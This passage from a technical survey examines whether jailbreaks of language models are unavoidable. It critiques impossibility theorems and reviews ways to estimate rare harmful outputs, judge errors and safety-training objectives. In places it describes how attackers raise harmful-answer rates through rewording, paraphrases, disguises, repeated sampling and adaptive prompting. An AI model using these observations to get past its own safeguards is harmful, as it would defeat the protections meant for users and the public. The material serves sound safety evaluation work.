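Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier can escape their bound when the data has a very large density, and they show that this matters in practice. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing every pixel with a block of identical pixels. This adds thousands of dimensions, which by itself should make attacks easier. But it also makes the images more concentrated, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the best possible classifier is no easier to fool once the size of the change is scaled to match. They conclude that asking whether adversarial examples are inevitable is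 "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured. Asking whether jailbreaks are inevitable is ill-posed for the same reason.

The later theorem, for language models, is weaker because $\gamma_s$ describes the outcome of training, which a developer can change, whereas the density factor in the image theorem describes the data and is the same for every classifier.

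### What counts as one answer

An even spread over the simplex favors no answer on the list, so a typical point gives harmful answers a total probability close to their share of the list. In the worked case this is 6%, slightly above the 5% threshold, and the result depends heavily on whether it is above or below that threshold.

| Harmful answers out of 1,000 | Safe zone's share of the simplex | Lower bound if $\gamma_s = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$ | $\gamma_s$ at which the bound is empty |
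|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 94% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 55% | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 9.4% | 0.91 | 11 |
| 70 | 0.3% | 0.997 | 350 |

Su and colleagues argue that harmful answers will be numerous in practice because the training corpus contains many and nobody can write enough safe ones by hand to outnumber them. They therefore propose E-RLHF, a modified training objective that aims to expand the set of safe responses.

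But the number of answers depends on how one divides up text. Suppose we count each of the 940 safe answers twice, once with "Sorry" at the start and once without. There are now 1,880 safe answers and still 60 harmful ones. With $\gamma_s = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the bound drops from 0.906 to about 0.00004, even though no model behaves differently. A training method can't spread models evenly under both ways of counting, so $\gamma_s$ has to change as well. Neither list of answers is more natural than the other, so we can't assume that $\gamma_s$ is close to 1.

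Language models also assign very unequal probabilities to possible answers. A few stock refusals may have nearly all the probability, while thousands of other safe answers together have almost none. The number of possible harmful texts therefore poorly predicts how often a model writes one.

### The attacker's reach

The theorem accounts for wording only through $\varepsilon$, and its proof doesn't show that rewording can achieve a given shift. The mixture theorem does derive a prompt's effect from how the model responds to context, but only if the model is the right kind of mixture.

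If the attacker can raise the total probability of harmful answers by $\varepsilon \geq p$, every model is open to attack, even one that starts from zero, whatever the geometry or the training. If $\varepsilon < p$, the attacker can succeed only against models that already give harmful answers a probability of at least $p - \varepsilon$ when asked plainly. The theorem needs the simplex only in this second case, which doesn't cover the most worrying attacks. Those attacks find a wording that often gets a model to comply when it almost never complies with a plain request.

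Experience with real models suggests that large shifts are possible. In the 2024 tests, an automated attack that reworded requests often succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat, but it succeeded much less often after a little more training, so an attacker's reach also depends on training. A proof that jailbreaks are unavoidable would have to show that no useful model can keep this reach small, but the theorem takes the reach as given.

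Researchers studying image classifiers have begun to replace such general assumptions with facts about networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) studies networks with random weights and cites earlier proofs that adversarial examples exist for trained two-layer networks. A comparable result for language models would derive, from the properties of the network, how much a change of wording can change its answers.

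### The line between harmful and safe

The theorem divides answers into harmful and safe, and then divides models at the threshold $p$. The choice of $p$ is arbitrary, but it can change the bound greatly. In the worked case with $\gamma_s = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, raising $p$ from 5% to 7% cuts the lower bound from 0.91 to 0.09. The higher threshold would make little difference to an attacker, who would need about 14 attempts on average instead of 20.

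Answers also differ in how much they help an attacker. Vague or incorrect instructions may count as harmful even if they are useless, so a model can count as jailbroken under the theorem without giving an attacker much help. Someone might also assemble dangerous instructions from several answers that are each harmless alone. This would not count as a jailbreak under the theorem, which considers each answer separately.

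Su and colleagues say their framework may not fully cover multi-round conversations, where models can reason and complete tasks step by step. They also hold the ground truth and the distribution of prompts fixed, although both change over time. A new discovery could make a previously harmless answer dangerous, which would move a model into the harmful zone without any change to its weights.

### Later arguments from other premises

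In the more recent *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) cite Su and colleagues and build on the idea that tuning leaves harmful answers possible. They consider a tuned model together with a filter that may query the model only $q$ times for each prompt. They state that the harmful rate then stays above some positive constant, but they explicitly don't claim that alignment is impossible.

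The proposition is too broad as stated, because a filter that ignores the model and always refuses makes no queries and has a harmful rate of zero. The proposition does hold for filters that must return one of $q$ sampled answers, but the constant can be negligible. If each sample has a 1% chance of being harmful, the probability that all 16 samples are harmful is $10^{-32}$.

In their experiments, Dutt and colleagues found much higher rates. For the 120-billion-parameter model, the largest in their main results, the best filter cut the harmful rate from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. The rate was still falling at the largest number of queries they tried, although they describe it as a plateau above zero. Keyword rules decided which answers counted as harmful, and the filter also picked answers by a keyword score. The figures are therefore evidence that these filters were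 weak on the chosen prompts, but they don't establish a minimum harmful rate for better filters.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) treats inputs as points in a continuous space and the model's behaviour as a real-analytic function, which is so smooth that its values on any small open region determine its values on the whole connected region around it. If the model matches a required behaviour exactly throughout a region of harmful inputs, it must follow the same formula on benign inputs, where the requirements differ, so no single setting of the weights can satisfy both sets of requirements.

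The contradiction depends on the word "exactly". The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ is real-analytic, yet it is within $10^{-9}$ of 0 for all $x$ below $-21$ and of 1 for all $x$ above 21. A model could likewise come very close to refusing every harmful input and answering every benign one. Also, actual prompts are separate strings of tokens, so they don't fill an open region, and matching a function at separate points doesn't determine it elsewhere.

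Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that alignment has limits by extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. He defines alignment as processing acceptable prompts and blocking undesirable ones. That is a much larger task than refusing one concept, so a limit on it need not apply to the smaller task. Similarly, no procedure can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers can prove that many particular programs do.

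## How much harmful probability remains, and can it be measured?

None of the impossibility arguments quantifies the harmful probability that a real model keeps after training. A tester can estimate it for a single prompt by sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones, but this takes more samples the rarer harmful answers are. Estimating it for a whole concept also requires accounting for all the wordings that nobody has tried.

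### Rare answers and many attempts

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ independent samples are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

If each sample has probability $p = 10^{-6}$ of being harmful, a million samples give a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. The expected number is one, but 37% of such runs contain none and some contain several. Raising the chance of seeing at least one to 95% takes about 3 million samples.

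A large service receives a million requests from different people, even though few people would send the same prompt a million times. Suppose it handles a billion prompts a day and one in 10,000 asks for something harmful. If each of these 100,000 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the service has about a 10% chance of giving at least one on any one day and a 63% chance within ten days.

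In practice, the probability of a harmful answer differs from prompt to prompt. If it is $p_i$ for prompt $i$, the chance of at least one harmful answer is $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the aggregate risk in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They found that it can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful answer.

### What a clean test establishes

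If $n$ samples contain no harmful answer, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 10,000 clean samples, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side and gives 3.7 in 10,000. The method also works when some answers are harmful. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from about 5 to 18 in 10,000.

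If a test of this size finds no harmful answers, that is what we would expect from a model that never gives one, but it is also compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million further samples would contain about 300 harmful answers.

The limit applies only to what the tester sampled. It covers the harmful probability of a single prompt if the tester drew 10,000 answers to that prompt, but the average over the distribution of prompts if the tester drew one answer to each of 10,000 random prompts. Suppose one wording in a thousand always produces a harmful answer and the rest never do. A test with 10,000 fresh wordings would almost certainly include a harmful one, whereas a test with 1,000 answers to each of ten wordings would miss them all 99% of the time. Fresh prompts are never worse for finding a first failure, but they give almost no information about any particular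 prompt, because a single refusal only shows (at 95% confidence) that the prompt's harmful probability is below 95%.

Repeating the same prompt reveals failures that a single answer doesn't show. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. For each request, they took one answer by greedy decoding, then sampled 10,000 more, and used a judge model to classify which answers were harmful.

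| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are small models, most of them from 2024, so the percentages don't apply to the largest systems of 2026. The table also shows that models with similar greedy results can differ widely when sampled repeatedly. Phi-4 did only slightly better than Llama-3.1-8B on single greedy answers, but after 10,000 samples it had given harmful answers to far fewer requests.

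### Harmful openings beneath a refusal

A tester with access to a model's token probabilities can follow its likely answers directly instead of sampling them. Kapoor and colleagues do this by building a tree of possible answers. At each of the first eight token positions, their method extends every branch with the most probable next tokens until their combined probability reaches 99%, with a limit of two tokens per branch. The tree therefore has at most $2^8 = 256$ endings. A judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, labels each ending as harmful or safe, and the method adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

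Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to four open models and 100 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, no model gave a harmful answer to any request. The harmful probability in the trees was 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.4% for each of two Qwen2.5 models and 21.1% for Mistral-7B. At that rate, sampling one answer per request from Mistral would produce a harmful opening for about one request in five. When they applied a fixed set of known disguises to the requests, the harmful probability rose sharply in all four models and became higher in both Qwen models than in Mistral.

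The method counts discarded branches as unknown and doesn't rescale the ones it keeps, so its result is a lower limit on the probability of an eight-token opening that the judge would call harmful. The 21% for Mistral is therefore good evidence of a problem. The 0.2% for Llama is weak evidence of safety, because the discarded branches could hold much more. Even if the kept tokens held 99% of the probability at every step, up to $1 - 0.99^8$, or 7.7%, could be missing after eight steps, which is almost 40 times the figure for Llama. The cap of two tokens per step can make the loss much larger. If the top two held 90% at each step, the tree would retain only 43% of the total.

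Eight tokens are also only about six words, which can show that a model is about to comply but can hardly contain usable instructions. The measurement might be too high for complete answers, because a model can start to comply and then stop, or too low, because it can start with a warning and then comply. So the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the residual harmful probability $H$, which concerns whole answers.

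Kapoor and colleagues compared their measure with full answers. They disguised 30 of the requests in 18 ways each to make 540 prompts, sampled 100 answers per prompt from each model, and had a different judge label the answers. The rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model, so the trees are reasonably good at picking out the riskier prompts. But the comparison can't confirm a value as small as 0.2%, because 100 samples at that rate would usually contain no harmful answers.

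### Estimating rare answers with an unsafe copy

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost of sampling by first making harmful answers common. They build an unsafe copy of the model by adjusting its internal activations, sample from the copy, and correct for the change. This is called importance sampling. If the copy gives a certain harmful answer a thousand times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. Write $q$ for the copy's distribution and let $h(y)$ be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The estimate from $k$ sampled answers is

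$$\hat H = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i), \qquad y_i \sim q.$$

Its average over many repetitions is exactly $H$, provided that the copy can give every harmful answer the original can give.

The copy must be unsafe without being too different from the original. A strong adjustment produces many harmful answers, but the original would hardly ever write them, so they get almost no weight in the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore tune the strength of the adjustment, how many tokens it applies to before the original model takes over, and how much of the original's distribution to mix in. They choose these settings using a tenth of the requests and then use them for all. On their benchmarks, the method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. They could estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$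 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be far too low in almost every run. Suppose the original model gives one kind of harmful answer with probability $10^{-4}$ and another with probability $10^{-3}$, but the unsafe copy gives the second kind with probability only $10^{-5}$. If each run samples 1,000 answers from the copy, about 99 runs in 100 will contain none of the second kind and give an estimate of about $10^{-4}$, which is 11 times too low. In the remaining run, one such answer will raise the estimate to about 0.1. A developer who runs the test once will therefore probably underestimate the probability of harmful answers.

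As Angell and colleagues use it, the method therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. Markov's inequality can provide a crude lower bound, because a nonnegative estimate exceeds 20 times its true average at most 5% of the time. An estimate of $10^{-4}$ thus supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that $H$ is at least $5 \times 10^{-6}$. There is no matching upper bound, which a guarantee of refusal needs.

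Very small estimates are also hard to check. Angell and colleagues report one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$, but their reference values come from 10,000 ordinary samples, which are too few to distinguish this estimate from zero or from $10^{-6}$. Their plot of the comparison leaves out requests whose reference value is zero. The evidence that the method works therefore comes mainly from probabilities of about one in 10,000 or higher.

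Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend the token scores of an unsafe copy with those of the original model in varying proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. In their tests on Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original's share rose, so they extend the line to a share of 1 to estimate the original's own rate. For example, if the rate is 10% at a share of 0.4 and 1% at 0.6, the estimate is one in 10,000.

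They took requests that drew no harmful answers in 100 samples and tested whether this method could identify the ones that drew at least one in 100,000. It matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples. It also beat importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling used the unsafe copy without the tuning that Angell and colleagues rely on. The test mainly measures whether the method ranks requests correctly, not how accurate each probability is. Nothing guarantees that the line stays straight beyond the range where they can measure it.

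### A lower bound that is certain

Nazeri and colleagues compute a bound that holds with certainty for a given prompt, rule of harm and decoding setting. Like Kapoor and colleagues, they explore a tree of possible answers, but they search specifically for harmful branches. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model, and use the difference between the two groups' average internal states as a direction associated with harm. The search then extends the partial answers that are both probable and well aligned with this direction. Whenever the safety oracle flags a partial answer, the search adds its probability to a running total and stops extending it.

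The total is a lower bound on the true harmful probability, because the flagged branches don't overlap and an answer that has become harmful stays harmful. If the direction guides the search poorly, the search finds less harmful probability, so the bound is lower but still valid. More computation can raise the bound but can't lower it.

In one experiment on Phi-4, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answer and the Clopper–Pearson interval ran from 0 to 26%. The upper limit is so high because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about a dozen full answers. The tree search gave a lower bound of $2 \times 10^{-14}$, which leaves a range of 13 orders of magnitude for the true probability. With Llama 3.2 3B and a different prompt, the interval ran from 0 to 5% and the lower bound was $4 \times 10^{-7}$.

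The Llama result is enough to refute a claim that the harmful probability on that prompt is below $10^{-9}$, but the Phi-4 result doesn't refute any claim a developer would need to make. Neither result could confirm a claim of safety, because a search that finds little harm may have missed the branches that contain it. The oracle in both experiments was only a list of three terms, so it could flag a wrong or useless answer that contained one of them.

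In principle, a tree could also give a guaranteed upper bound on the harmful probability, by adding up the probabilities of complete safe answers and subtracting the total from 1. But safe answers vary greatly in wording, and any probability the search drops counts towards the bound. A search that kept 99.9% of the probability at each step of a 100-token answer would still lose 9.5% overall. To bring the bound down to one in a million, it could lose no more than about $10^{-8}$ at each step, which would make the tree impossibly large.

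### Limits for a stated distribution of prompts

Upper limits are easier to obtain for an average over prompts. Lumos, a programming language by Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), lets a tester specify exactly which distribution of prompts a limit covers. The tester describes possible scenarios as a graph, such as a network of related questions, and writes a program that picks random pieces of the graph and turns them into prompts. The program sends each prompt to the model, and an external judge marks the response. Lumos then uses the number of failures to compute an interval for the failure rate, with an upper and a lower limit, usually by the Clopper–Pearson method.

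In one of their examples, the program picks three connected questions at random and asks them in turn, and the conversation counts as safe only if all three responses are safe. In another version, the choice of the second question depends on whether the model refused the first. The interval is still valid because the whole conversation counts as one observation. Separate conversations must be independent and come from the same distribution, so the judge and other tools must not carry anything over from one run to the next.

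Chaudhary and colleagues report, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts. This lower limit on failure is useful evidence of a fault. If the same procedure gave an upper limit of 0.1% for another model, that limit would hold only for the prompt distribution specified in the program, not for prompts that an attacker chose.

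The methods therefore differ in both the direction of the bound and the prompts it covers.

| Method | Result for harmful probability | Prompts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Estimate without a bound | One prompt |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Certain lower bound | One prompt |
| Clopper–Pearson interval on repeated answers (Nazeri and colleagues) | Upper and lower limits at a stated confidence | One prompt |
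| Lumos (Chaudhary and colleagues) | Upper and lower limits at a stated confidence | Average over a distribution the tester defines |

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical limits of this kind are the strongest guarantees possible for deployed systems. This claim is fair for a tester who can only send prompts to a model and read the answers, but it is too strong in general, because the domain certificates of Emde and colleagues hold for every prompt.

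### How much a paraphrase changes

A precise estimate of harmful probability for one prompt is less useful because similar prompts can have very different probabilities. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The paraphrases contained no tricks and were meant to resemble the different ways people might ask for the same thing, but they still shifted the estimated harmful probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase.

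The highest of 25 estimates is probably too high, because picking the maximum favours estimates that err upward. But when Angell and colleagues sampled normally from the paraphrases with the highest estimates, harmful answers did appear sooner. The request concerned prejudice, where the line between discussing a view and promoting it is less clear than for weapons, so shifts might typically be smaller for more clear-cut concepts.

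This result matters more for a guarantee about a concept than measuring one prompt more accurately. A developer could measure the probability for the original wording perfectly, find that it is one in a million, and still be wrong by a factor of about 200,000 if they assumed the same probability for another wording with the same meaning.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger sample

Jones and colleagues try to predict the risk from the worst prompt in a large deployment using a much smaller test. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors*, a summary of the work, gives the example of a jailbreak technique that fails thousands of times in testing but succeeds within a million attempts in use. The test has no successes to count, but the probability of a harmful response to each prompt still gives warning, because some prompts come much closer to succeeding than others.

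Let $Q(n)$ be the harmful probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. It roughly indicates the worst prompt to expect among $n$ random ones. Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's harmful probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ becomes a straight line at high scores. It follows that

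$$-\log Q(n) = C\, n^{-\kappa},$$

where $C$ and $\kappa$ are positive constants. The method estimates them by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a harmful probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, and the formula multiplies it by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase in prompts.

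| Number of prompts $n$ | $Q(n)$ | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024 and their pretrained versions. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. To save computation, in most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword instead of the probability of any harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

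The errors are less reassuring across all test sizes. Forecasts of the worst request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

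A smaller experiment sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. That is useful for deciding where to look for problems, but a poor basis for guaranteeing that none exist.

The forecast is prone to error partly because the line is fitted to so few points. In the worked example, if the value at 1,000 prompts were 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%. The forecast also assumes that the test shows the shape of the tail. If one wording in a million works every time for a reason unrelated to why the others come close, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of missing it, and the fitted line won't reflect it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders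 of magnitude, but going from a thousand test prompts to a billion in use would take six.

Attackers pose a more basic problem, because the method assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model's answers. After a few rounds, an attacker's prompts may have little in common with the test set, and a forecast for random prompts then doesn't predict how often the attacker will succeed.

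Angell and colleagues also used their estimates of harmful probability to forecast the worst case on new prompts. They pooled their 7,725 paraphrases, written by Grok-3, estimated the risk from a random 30%, and predicted it well for the other 70%. Because the split was random, almost every request had paraphrases in both parts, so the test shows only that some of Grok-3's paraphrases help to predict others. It doesn't show that the method works for new requests or for wordings from another source.

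This method can estimate how soon harmful behavior is likely to appear, but it can't test whether a uniform limit on harmful probability exists, because its formula rules one out. As $n$ grows, $C\,n^{-\kappa}$ approaches zero, so $Q(n)$ approaches 1. Whatever the test results, the fitted curve implies that some prompt will eventually succeed almost every time. If a model's harmful probability really were below one in a million on every prompt, $Q(n)$ would have to level off, which this curve can't do.

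Wu and Hilton's earlier *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* treats the choice of prompt and the rarity of the output as one problem. It defines a distribution of inputs mathematically and estimates how often a small model's most probable output has some property. Wu and Hilton study this because a change in the inputs can make a rare output much more common.

### Errors by the judge

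All of these figures depend on a rule that decides which answers are harmful, and for large samples that rule is usually another model. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless answers and misses a share $m$ of harmful ones. The rate it reports is then

$$(1-m)\,H + f\,(1-H).$$

If the harmful probability $H$ is one in a million and the judge's false-positive rate $f$ is one in a thousand, the reported rate is about one in a thousand, and nearly all the flagged answers are harmless. A judge that is 99.9% accurate on harmless answers is good enough to measure a harmful probability of 20% but useless for measuring one in a million.

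False alarms matter most in results like those of Angell and colleagues, where a request counts as a failure if even one answer in 10,000 is flagged. With a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of requests. The judge's rate seems to have been lower for Olmo-3-7B. Only 17.9% of requests drew a flagged answer, so if the false alarm rate was the same on every request, it was at most about one in 50,000. The rate may well have been higher for other models, particularly if their refusals discussed the subject at greater length.

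A person can correct false alarms by reading the flagged answers, which are few when harm is rare. Missed harmful answers are harder to find because they are among thousands of refusals. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers at random, a test that finds none still gives an upper limit on their probability, which only doubles from 3 to 6 in 10,000. But if the judge always misses one type of harmful answer, no number of samples can limit the probability of that type.

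The judge's threshold also affects the result. Angell and colleagues use a judge that scores answers on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, and they count answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. Kapoor and colleagues cite a proposal to replace the single verdict with separate scores for whether an answer breaks the rules, has useful substance, and is accurate. But a judge model may be too weak at chemistry to score the accuracy of nerve agent instructions.

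### Reading a published refusal rate

Developers usually publish refusal rates measured on a few hundred requests per subject. Claude Opus 5, for example, refused all 300 test requests on election integrity. If the average harmful probability on such requests were 5%, the chance of 300 refusals would be about one in 5 million. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model rarely complies with requests like those in the test.

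The 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 1%, assuming that the 300 requests are a random sample from a larger population and that the judge made no mistakes. People write or select the requests in a benchmark, so it is hard to say what that population would be. Even if the limit is correct, a million similar requests could produce up to 10,000 harmful answers.

The limit for any single concept is much weaker, because election integrity covers many different harmful requests, from false voting instructions to fake grassroots campaigns. If the 300 requests were spread evenly over 30 concepts, each concept would have ten, and ten refusals give an upper limit of 26% on its average harmful probability. To lower the limit for one concept to one in a million, Anthropic would need about 3 million harmless answers on that concept alone, and even those would limit only the average over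 the wordings tested.

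## Can other training methods close the gap?

No test can cover every wording of a request, so some researchers have changed the training instead, hoping the model will also refuse requests worded in ways the training data doesn't include. They have altered the reference distribution, set limits on expected harm, spread refusal across more of the network, and kept dangerous knowledge out of the model.

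### A safer reference

On a harmful prompt, the KL penalty holds the tuned model close to a reference model that might well comply. Su and colleagues blame this for part of the problem. Their alternative, E-RLHF, gives the reference model a safe version $x_s$ of the harmful prompt $x$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_s)\big).$$

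The safe version can ask for something harmless instead, or it can be the original request with an opening sentence that asks for an ethical answer, as in their experiments. Harmless prompts keep the ordinary penalty. The best solution has the familiar form with one substitution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x_s)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Su and colleagues claim that this erases some harmful answers completely. Any answer that the reference model could give to $x$ but not to $x_s$ now has zero probability. The mathematics is correct, but a softmax model has no such answers, because it gives every answer some probability on every prompt. A developer could create them by removing the reference model's least likely tokens, as top-p decoding does. The KL penalty would then be infinite for any tuned model that gave those answers a positive probability. Every softmax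 model does, so the objective could not be used to compare them.

In practice, E-RLHF has the same effect as changing the reward. Ordinary RLHF would reach the same solution if each answer to a harmful prompt earned a bonus of

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

In the earlier example, the reference model complied with probability 0.9, refusal earned 2 more units of reward than compliance, and $\beta$ was 0.1. If the opening sentence cuts the reference model's probability of complying to 0.3, its odds of complying fall by a factor of 21. The tuned model's odds fall by the same factor, from $1.9 \times 10^{-8}$ to about $9 \times 10^{-10}$. Raising the reward gap by 0.3 units would have about the same effect.

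In 2024, Su and colleagues tested E-DPO, which applies this idea to DPO, on a public model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. They took requests from two benchmarks and averaged attack success over plain requests and ten kinds of attack. They measured general helpfulness with MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10.

| Model | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench | MT-Bench |
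|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 44.5% | 40.1% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 42.0% | 28.4% | 6.8 |
| E-DPO | 37.0% | 20.9% | 6.6 |

The improvement over DPO is modest, and the model remained easy to misuse. It answered 23.5% of undisguised HarmBench requests harmfully. The table shows results for the best of four opening sentences, which Su and colleagues compared on these same benchmarks. With the other three, the model answered between 38.6% and 41.9% of HarmBench requests harmfully, and one of them did slightly worse than plain DPO on AdvBench.

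The method also depends on recognising harmful prompts in the training data. Su and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate each prompt and changed the reference only for those it rated as harmful. When they added the sentence to every prompt, three of the four versions did worse than DPO on HarmBench. A disguised request rated as harmless would keep its old reference, so the derivation covers only training prompts flagged as harmful.

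### Limits on expected harm

A developer can also measure harm separately from helpfulness and set a limit on it. Dai and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 under the name Safe RLHF. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, explain that it trains a second scoring network, the cost model $c(x,y)$, to rate how harmful an answer is. The language model then earns as much reward as it can subject to

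$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d.$$

During training, a weight on the cost adjusts as the average changes, to balance helpfulness against the limit $d$.

The average in this condition covers prompts as well as answers. Suppose a harmful answer counts as 1, a harmless one counts as 0, and the limit $d$ is 0.001. If a wording makes up one prompt in 2,000, the model can answer it harmfully every time and add only 0.0005 to the average, half the limit. The condition rules this out only if $d$ is smaller than the wording's share of the prompts.

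The limit is even looser if harmless answers can have negative scores. In Safe RLHF, a positive score marks an answer as unsafe. If harmless answers score $-1$, harmful ones score $+9$, and $d$ is 0, one answer in ten can be harmful, because nine harmless answers offset it exactly.

Pandit and colleagues replace the adjustable weight with a fixed one, $\lambda$. Write $J_R$ for the average reward and $J_C$ for the average cost minus $d$. Their objective is

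$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(J_C(\pi),\, 0\big),$$

so a model pays only for the amount by which it exceeds the limit. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best solution and $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ the best model that stays within the limit. Since $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ pays no penalty and $\hat\pi$ does at least as well overall,

$$\lambda \max\big(J_C(\hat\pi),\, 0\big) \le J_R(\hat\pi) - J_R(\pi_{\text{safe}}).$$

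If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the average cost exceeds the limit by at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$. (The paper's theorem also allows rewards as low as $-R_{\max}$, in which case $\lambda$ must be twice as large as the theorem states.) With rewards of up to 10, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.001 requires a $\lambda$ of 10,000. Pandit and colleagues train with a moderate $\lambda$ chosen without reference to $R_{\max}$, so the theorem may guarantee very little about the models they trained.

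The word "certifiable" overstates what the theorem proves. Pandit and colleagues write that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)" because a limit on every answer would make training brittle. But in their introduction, they call guarantees for each instance essential against jailbreaks.

Pandit and colleagues' cost model addresses a separate problem. Safe RLHF trains its cost model partly on comparisons, so even when both answers are harmless, the model has to rate one as more harmful. Five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, and Pandit and colleagues construct a case in which the comparisons lead the model to classify a safe answer as unsafe. They train on the labels alone, and the resulting classifier agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time. That is useful for training, but an 8% error rate is far too high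 to support a 0.1% limit on actual harm.

### The whole distribution of costs

An average can also hide rare but very harmful answers, as Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. They compare the tuned model's costs with the reference model's at every quantile. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of a model's answers do not exceed, so $Q(0.99)$ marks the start of the worst 1%. The tuned model's costs are stochastically smaller if $Q_\pi(q) \le Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)$ for every $q$.

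This condition is hard to optimise directly, so training instead requires a minimum value of

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\; 0\big)\, dq.$$

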